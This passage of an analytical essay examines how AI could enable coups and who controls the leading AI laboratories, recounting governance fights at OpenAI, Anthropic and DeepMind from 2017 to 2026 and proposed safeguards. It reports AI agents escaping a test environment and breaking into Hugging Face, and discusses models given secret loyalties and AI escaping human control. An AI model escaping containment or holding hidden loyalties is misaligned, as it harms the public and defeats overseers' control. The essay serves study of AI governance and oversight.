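Whistleblowers become more useful and fewer as a project automates, since a plot with five members has fewer people who might talk than one with a hundred. But to get down to five, the leader has to dismiss researchers, hand the security checks to AI and ask for exemptions from her own rules. Many people will see some of these steps, and some may speak out before they lose access. Forethought worries that a war or an emergency would make each step look reasonable.

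Legitimacy also restrains leaders who still depend on people. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a paper on AI and law, argues that strong states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate. It also argues that AI systems that can break the law and cannot be punished will make authoritarian states less secure. This second point is serious if control of AI fails. If the systems do obey, simulated loyalty is enough, because a drone can guard a building without feeling any loyalty. Davidson draws the opposite lesson from Ghana, where the soldiers gave up because they needed the rest of society to cooperate. A junta that could automate the rest of society would not need its cooperation.

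Roff considers the objection that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror, and answers that whether they do depends on the regime's resources and technology. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, similarly note that a state that won an AI race might be unable to remain stable. The obstacles seem likely to delay sole command for some time, but most weaken as automation spreads.

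### How much laboratory work AI did in 2026

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports on internal data published by Anthropic. According to the article's text, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code entering the company's production codebase, a lower figure than the one in the headline. Before February 2025 the share was tiny. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder calls the real productivity gain unclear, and Anthropic says that AI does not yet design its own successors without people.

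A walkout could still seriously harm the project, even though twelve or thirteen engineers can now ship as much code as a hundred did in 2024. The project needs researchers while AI can't design its successors alone, and a small team can hold up all of the work if nothing goes ahead without its approval. So a leader at Anthropic probably couldn't have dismissed the researchers in 2026 without falling behind. But Claude's share of the code rose from a low level to more than 80% in less than a year and a half, so a researcher who plans to use his influence next year may find that he has much less of it.

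### Safeguards, and who gains from them

Forethought proposes rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to spread power over AI among several parties. Each of these proposals strengthens some factions at the expense of others, and a faction that understands this can try to take control of how the proposal is carried out.

| Safeguard | Whom it strengthens | How a faction could capture it |
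|---|---|---|
| Rules that AI must follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Courts, legislators, and the staff who write and test the rules | Control the official reading of the law, or retrain the system |
| Divided command over military AI | Officers below the top | Promote loyal officers |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Safety staff and outside auditors | Choose the auditors, or limit what they see |
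| Security that also binds senior executives | The security team | Appoint its head |
| Shared access to the best systems | Staff, directors, legislators, other companies | Choose who gets access, or give them an inferior version |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Rival laboratories | Supply the AI that the others use to design theirs |

Rules work least well when people disagree about who holds lawful authority, which is when a coup is most likely. A cautious designer might train systems to do nothing in such a dispute, but this would favour whoever moves first. In Davidson's example, the 10% succeed because the 90% do nothing.

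Armies may not accept rules that require AI to refuse unlawful orders. According to *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they want machines that act as extensions of their will, and even countries that expect soldiers to refuse unlawful orders would probably not want a weapon that did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that helped avert nuclear war.

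Forethought therefore also suggests safeguards that rely less on a machine's judgement. Different groups of weapons could report to different officers, or a large operation could require several people's approval. Each weapon could have a remote off-switch that works regardless of what the AI does. A more speculative idea is to bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. All of these are meant to keep W above one, so a general who needs weapons from ten officers would still have to win their cooperation, much like a general without AI.

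The report recommends that laboratories let independent auditors see a model's internals, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. Several people should review each change to that code, and the company should keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places so that later tampering can be detected. These measures would give safety staff real influence over a chief executive, but they would also give a lot of power to the security team, who would become guardians in the sense of the dilemma. An audit that uses the leading laboratory's own AI is weaker still, because that AI could have the same hidden loyalty.

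Politicians may be quick to use the risk of AI-enabled coups to gain control of the laboratories. A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's report described, without endorsing it, a cynical scenario in which a government responds to that risk by installing its own allies to supervise or lead the laboratories. The faction that decides what counts as a coup risk can also decide whom to remove for causing it. A central government project raises the same worry on a larger scale. Forethought advises against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because nobody outside the project would be capable enough to check its systems.

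Forethought proposes sharing access to AI systems according to what they can do. Staff and auditors would get systems that can do AI research, so that nobody can give a system a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. People who defend critical systems would get hacking tools first. Almost everyone, including opposition parties, would get strategic advice, while military systems would stay restricted and several government bodies would monitor them. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to its own staff, a few customers and partners including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, who could use it for defence. This gave other companies access, but Anthropic chose which ones. A leader could likewise meet a duty to share by choosing only parties that depend on her.

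According to the report, a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but some may survive because no single party can abolish them. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and powerful people will resist losing access they already have. The report also predicts that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so preventing such opportunities helps. These arguments are plausible while several companies and agencies still need one another, but much less so once one of them has a decisive lead.

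Forethought recommends that separate human teams control different stages of AI development, even after AI can do the work unaided, so that no leader can complete it alone. Those teams would have influence only because the rules required their involvement, and they would slow the project down. A leader in a race could cite that delay to justify dismissing them.

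## Crises of control at the laboratories, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2026, people at the leading laboratories fought several times over who should command the systems they were building. No AI could yet do the researchers' work, which gave them considerable power over their leaders, and the outcome sometimes depended on which leader they would work for. None of these systems gave its controller a decisive advantage, and the losers could usually leave and start or join a rival. The fights still show which means of control people tried and which ones worked.

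### Musk's terms for OpenAI, 2017

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk as its most prominent backer. That June, Sam Altman suggested to Musk that five people, including the two of them and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what "the good of the world" required. By November he was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

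These plans are public because Musk later sued. During the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published a selection of the founders' emails chosen to help its case, though the most important exchange also became a court exhibit.

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI needed far more money. Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI, but that spending on it would have to grow exponentially every year. He, Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it.

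Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. In an email of 13 September he also described a board on which Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats and he, as the main investor, could appoint four directors. New investors and independent directors would join until the board had twelve or sixteen members.

| Board size | Musk's appointees | Founders' seats | Others | Musk's share of the votes |
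|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. His own appointees could have prevented that change. Adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so on a board of seven any two could block it. Two of Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven, and his majority with it, indefinitely. He wrote the email late at night, and lawyers might have closed the gap, but under the terms as written nobody could have made him give up control.

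A week afterwards Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had nearly made a mistake. They wrote to Musk that the proposed structure would let him end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he disliked, so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

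Musk had told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed. Few researchers have had more leverage, but they expected to lose it once the company was really on track to AGI, because the company would then matter far more than any individual in it.

They also explained that they had almost accepted because they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pushed on control because their shares seemed good enough. In selectorate theory's terms, a private reward had nearly bought their agreement to a leader they could not remove. They wrote that Altman had stood his ground and was a better counterbalance to Musk than they were. But they told him that they couldn't fully trust his judgement either, and didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

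Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He then proposed merging it into Tesla, his car company. According to OpenAI, its team didn't want to work there. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and that December he wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

Musk's money had looked essential, but OpenAI found another source in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Musk could not replace the researchers as easily, and he didn't found his own AI company, xAI, until 2023.

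### Leaving OpenAI, and staying with Google

The next split came at the end of 2020, when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned. He and a group of colleagues, including his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said that he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI, and that gathering trusted people and pursuing one's own vision is more productive than arguing with someone else's. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from those who left.

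The group had no legal means of changing OpenAI's course, and they had to leave its models and computers behind. Their skills and their trust in one another were enough to raise $124 million within months. Altman kept command of OpenAI, but he now had a rival run by people who knew how it worked.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a continuing source of pressure on other companies. He asks each recruit who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious reason to believe this, since it justifies founding another competitor. The method also depends on several laboratories wanting the same people, so it would stop working if one pulled far enough ahead or no longer needed recruits.

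DeepMind's leaders tried to gain independence without leaving Google. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and promised an ethics board, whose members it never named. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and decided that a board made up mostly of its own senior executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

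Google owned DeepMind's shares, supplied its computers and funded the laboratory, which lost about £477 million in 2019. DeepMind's founders had their reputations and the loyalty of their staff, but to leave they would have needed another backer willing to fund years of research with little revenue. They did not leave as a group. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. This gave him more resources and influence inside Google, but not the independence he had asked for. Researchers may often settle for this kind of bargain, which gives them a great deal but not the power to refuse an order from the owner.

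### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's legal position was the reverse of Google's. The non-profit's board controlled the for-profit company and could dismiss its chief executive by majority vote. Investors had no seats or votes on the board, not even Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power.

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman and Brockman could be outvoted if the other four agreed.

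On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman in a video call at midday, California time, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft learned of the dismissal just before the public did.

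On Saturday 18 November, investors pressed the board to reinstate Altman. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security, and blamed a breakdown in communication. The directors gave the staff no specific example of what Altman had done.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to OpenAI's office to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. Murati now wanted him back, so the board replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board had also asked Amodei whether he would take the job and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, but neither happened. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

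On Monday 20 November 2023, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The number soon passed 700. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. Sutskever, who had voted with the board on Friday, also signed the letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

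Late on Tuesday 21 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman accepted an investigation and was not on the new board at first.

OpenAI's board used its legal power to appoint two chief executives in three days, and nobody needed a court to confirm its authority. It also controlled the building, where Altman had to wear a guest badge. It lost because almost nobody would work for the leaders it appointed.

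Many of the staff backed Altman because they liked him or thought the board had behaved badly. They also stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Microsoft's offer to hire them removed most of the risk of walking out. They could threaten to leave together and expect to go on doing much the same work, with the same people, on the same supplier's chips, instead of each having to look for a comparable job at the same time as hundreds of colleagues.

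The letter also showed employees within hours how many of their colleagues would refuse to work for the board, whereas the generals in Davidson's snap coups can't find out how many others would refuse. Some employees may have signed because everyone around them had, so the 700 signatures may not be 700 independent judgements in Altman's favour. Once most of the company had signed, anyone who held out risked being left in an empty laboratory with worthless shares.

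### What the directors were trying to do

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their rights, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him and that they had failed to foresee how badly the decision would destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board. The full report remains private, and the people who commissioned it had replaced the directors whose judgement it examined.

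Toner gave a different emphasis in a podcast interview that May, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, by then chairman, answered that the review had already rejected safety as the reason for Altman's removal. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a director who can't rely on what the chief executive tells her about safety has lost trust in him, even if no particular product alarms her.

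In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email because he feared what Altman would do if he found out. He had waited until directors friendly to Altman no longer had a majority. This was a sensible plan for winning the vote, but the directors seem to have planned much less for what would happen afterward.

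Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit he had helped to fund. It ended in May 2026 with a verdict that Musk had sued too late, which left unsettled whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises about the mission. The outcome suggests that a court can do little for a founder who loses command. Musk left in 2018, the company restructured in 2019, and by the time a jury heard the case OpenAI was among the most valuable companies in the world.

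### Safety staff

Safety researchers can't dismiss anyone and rarely control the money or the chips, but they can resign and tell the public why, as happened at OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever resigned in May. Jan Leike, who had led the superintelligence control team with him, left at the same time and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to July 2023, but Leike said his researchers had often struggled to get what they needed. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

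OpenAI had made this kind of protest expensive. Departing staff were asked in their exit papers to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused anyway, and estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. When journalists reported the terms in May, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise. Publicity worked quickly on an issue that would have been embarrassing for the company to fight and easy to concede, but it did not bring back the team or its computing power.

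In July 2026 staff tried publicity again with an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. That September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. Other staff spoke out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote that month that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Straits Times article *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

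Amodei called for a slowdown the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer, and he stressed that Anthropic's founders and employees had long struggled with the risks. The title resembles the July letter's, but that doesn't prove that the letter changed his mind. At most, a chief executive gives up less by saying something his staff are already saying in public.

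OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the beginning of October. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

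OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason. Balesni says he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. An outsider can't tell who is right, because a laboratory does need to stop leaks, but one that wanted to get rid of critics would probably give the same explanation.

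The three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, worried that former colleagues would now be afraid to speak and that the company might use the dismissals to pull back from METR. Wang urged employees to take a stand, much as they had in the letter of 2023, but conditions were much less favourable. In 2023 the staff were defending a popular chief executive, a rich company had offered to hire them all, and a share sale depended on the result. This time they would have had to confront the chief executive, without knowing the evidence, over three colleagues who were accused of mishandling secrets and were much easier to replace than 700 staff.

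Whatever the reason, the dismissals removed people who knew where an outside investigator should look. METR's access to the laboratory is less useful if employees think they could be fired for helping METR.

### The statements of 30 November 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, and Altman and Brockman published a statement of their own a few hours later. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes laws built on five principles:

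- developers would have to assess risks;
- outsiders would test and audit their models;
- independent evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies;
- a "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement;
- the pace of the most advanced development would be subject to control.

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Anthropic will begin with 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay.

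Some of Anthropic's changes affect the balance of power inside the company. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also started to require that its most sensitive training happen on computing clusters that few people can access. The first change puts more people on safety work. The second protects the model weights from theft, but also reduces the number of employees who can see what the company is doing with its best systems. Management made both changes and can reverse them.

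The waiting period could also matter to the factions. It gives the people who examine a new model only two weeks to object before the model starts doing work that they might otherwise withhold. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and imagines a case in which self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

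In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and first that people could still monitor what the model was doing. They oppose a race with a "sole winner", and would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. They say OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

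The new statement addresses the danger that a system "vastly beyond our understanding" might escape control even if it were perfectly aligned. In 2017 Brockman had worried about a different danger, that one man would control the system completely. The statement relies on competition between companies to prevent any one of them from gaining too much power. A limit on intelligence would do little to stop a chief executive from monopolising a system below the limit.

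Outsiders can't easily check whether either company keeps its word. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors, in its October filing for a stock market listing, about a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone judges when the safety work is finished and which research counts as safety work.

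Employees can check whether these promises are kept because they know when a training run starts and what the newest model is working on. Such a public promise binds a chief executive mainly if staff who see him break it will say so, and if losing them would be a setback for him. The treatment of people like Korbak therefore affects how far the statements can be relied on, whatever the truth about his dismissal. If safety staff stop talking to outsiders, outsiders will have no informed source on whether the promises are kept until embedded evaluators have as much access as an employee.

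### Would the staff win again?

Researchers with scarce skills prevailed over a funder in 2017 and, with Microsoft's money behind them, over a board with legal authority in 2023. Researchers lost to Google, which had both the legal authority and the money, and individual safety researchers have lost more often than they have won. So researchers seem to prevail when nearly all of them act together and another employer can give them chips. This pattern is based on a handful of disputes that became public. Laboratories may have settled many others quietly, perhaps in the leader's favor.

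In November 2023, the four directors of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive on a Friday, and by Monday 700 people had threatened to leave. If OpenAI had already had a system able to do the staff's research, that threat would have had little force, because the project could have run without them. Microsoft would have gained nothing by hiring them, but it owned the data centres and could have refused to run the system for the directors. The directors' one legal answer would have been that, under the agreements of the time, the board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI. That would have given the board a strong case in court, but it would still have had no chips to run the system on.

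Replacing the staff would remove the group that defeated the board, which is also the group most likely to stop the chief executive. The board's legal power would then prevail only if the administrators who hold the credentials followed its instructions. Three of the four directors worked elsewhere, while Altman was in the building every day and had hired or promoted many of the people who ran it. If Toner is right that the board heard about ChatGPT from Twitter, it could also have missed a far more important system that OpenAI was only using internally. A chief executive in that position could arrange sole access for himself months before the directors thought of voting.

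The real laboratories are somewhere between these two situations, since AI writes most of Anthropic's code but still needs people to build its successor. Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 warning applies once the company can do without the researchers who object, even if AI hasn't replaced every researcher.

None of the losers in these cases faced permanent exclusion. Musk, Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all later founded AI companies, and being able to do so made it easier to concede and probably kept the fights short. If one laboratory were about to gain a decisive lead, leaving would mean giving up any say in the future, so people who now resign might stay and fight, or act before their rivals do.

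In the 2023 crisis, Sutskever also had time to change his mind. He voted to remove Altman on Friday and signed the letter to bring him back on Monday. He could undo his vote because the staff and the weights were still in place and Altman was willing to return. If a faction had retrained the system over that weekend to obey only its own members, his change of mind would have been useless.

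## Who can overrule whom at the laboratories today

Somebody would need the right to order a halt, and people willing to carry it out, to stop a faction from retraining the system over a weekend. OpenAI has rewritten its rules on who has such rights since the crisis of November 2023, and Anthropic wrote new ones for its stock market listing in November 2026. Suppose each leading developer has just finished a model far stronger than its last, and people there disagree over whether to release it, use it only inside the company, or stop work on it. Who gets their way depends on rules that differ considerably between companies.

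### OpenAI

*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

Altman answers to two boards. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of it, but under a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the Foundation appoints and removes every director.

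The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee intervene directly by requiring changes to safety procedures or halting the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt releases is the clearest of its kind at any leading developer, but it doesn't cover internal use. If Altman kept a model for OpenAI's own researchers, the committee would have to find out that the model existed and argue that its authority over safety procedures extended to internal use.

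Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so if they voted to remove all of that board's members, most of them would lose their own seats on it. Altman was on both boards when the new structure took effect. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the memorandum protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

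OpenAI has given two members of its Foundation's board no vote on its commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board without a vote. They can warn of a problem, but they can't remove anyone unless colleagues who sit on both boards join them.

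Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff helped to decide the 2023 crisis, but Microsoft still doesn't choose any of OpenAI's directors. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, it owned about 27% of OpenAI's commercial company and had a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. The licence extended to models built after OpenAI reached AGI, which the earlier agreement had excluded, so the board lost its best legal argument for keeping a decisive system from Microsoft. The licence doesn't let Microsoft order or stop a release. But staff who moved to Microsoft after a split might be able to keep working with the same models, which would make a threat to walk out more believable.

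These arrangements may change again. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Altman has since ruled out listing before 2027, as SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports, and the draft prospectus remains private. Major terms can also change between drafts. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of all seven of Anthropic's drafts, finds that the first contained no founder share, which Anthropic added in a later amendment.

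### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share effectively decides the other three. Each founder also has ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express, so together the seven have about 61%. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no part in the founders' share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

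Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for leaving decisions about the new model to the board. The directors could presumably overrule the chief executive, as company directors generally can. But if no rule requires him to ask them first, he can release the model or deploy it internally unless they find out and step in.

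In September 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the safeguards, as the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recalls. Versions of the safety policy from 2024 and 2025 had the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards were good enough, then inform the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. Because the company can rewrite the policy, nobody outside its leadership has a right to enforce it.

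If the four directors whom the Trust elects wanted to halt the model and the other three didn't, the chief executive would need to win over only one of the four to prevent it. The Trust could then replace that director, and a new majority could dismiss the chief executive. That would take a vote of the trustees and then a vote of the directors, and the trustees all have other careers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat is empty, so the trustees could also split two against two.

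In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, security, policy and social enterprise. Trustees without technical knowledge would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

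Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Press accounts of the filing don't mention it having the power to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has. KSL also reports that the Trust's power to choose most of the directors makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee, where she helps pick candidates for the board.

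The Trust's powers also matter only if it uses them. In 2024 a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, complained that the Trust had not filled an empty board seat. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) again mentions a vacancy on the board that September. With one of seven seats empty, the remaining six directors could tie, and a tied vote would not stop a model already in use.

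### Changing the Trust and the founders' share

The Trust's original terms allowed several ways to amend it, as its outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees. The lawyers called this a failsafe against the trustees, and the required majority grew over time, as the technology became more powerful. A critic objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

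The listing gave control of the failsafe to a friendlier group. thezvi reads the new terms as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Business Standard describes these shares as tie-breakers. This is compatible with Stokel-Walker's observation that changing the structure requires several parties to agree, since the founders can't change it alone.

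In 2023 Altman and OpenAI's staff defeated the company's board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff could get a similar result against the Trust by voting, without putting the company at risk. This makes employees the group whose consent the founders most need. The employees with the most votes will tend to be those who joined early, received a lot of stock and pledged much of it. They are probably closer to the founders and more attached to the company's mission than most shareholders.

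The founders' share has no expiry date. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the process of ending it starts once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row, and that the company buys the share back for nothing 450 days later. If the share keeps its votes during those 540 days, one or two people could direct a majority for about a year and a half. Six of the 90-day waits that Dario Amodei proposes between generations of self-improving AI would fit into that time. thezvi expects the share to lapse only well after the date when Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI starts to transform the world faster than people can follow.

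After that, the public's shares would decide general votes, and the Trust would keep electing most of the directors. KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies stagger terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the directors in one year. If someone without Anthropic's sense of mission gained control of the Trust's share, the directors would still have a duty to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but that person would choose most of the people who interpret it.

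### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis runs the laboratory and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of the parent company, Alphabet. A council of Google employees reviews the safety of new models. Pichai answers to Alphabet's directors, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the shareholders' votes because their shares carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about a decisive model, the other shareholders could settle the matter. This gives Alphabet a possible check that neither xAI nor Meta has.

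xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive. SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in his hands, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* observes in comparing it with Anthropic's. He now has something like the position that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman refused to give him at OpenAI in 2017.

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta because his shares, like Page's and Brin's, carry ten votes each. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give every shareholder an extra nonvoting share, which lets a founder sell stock without losing votes. A stockholder challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery within days. Legal 500's lawyer expects Meta to fare better than the software company Cloudflare because Zuckerberg's votes were already in the charter, while Cloudflare's founders are in the same court for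 trying to add such control seven years after listing. Such a lawsuit can delay a change in the share structure, but it wouldn't take away Zuckerberg's existing control.

In all three companies, then, one or two people ultimately decide whether to stop the new model. Musk and Zuckerberg can each replace the directors who have the authority to give them orders.

### For and against founder control

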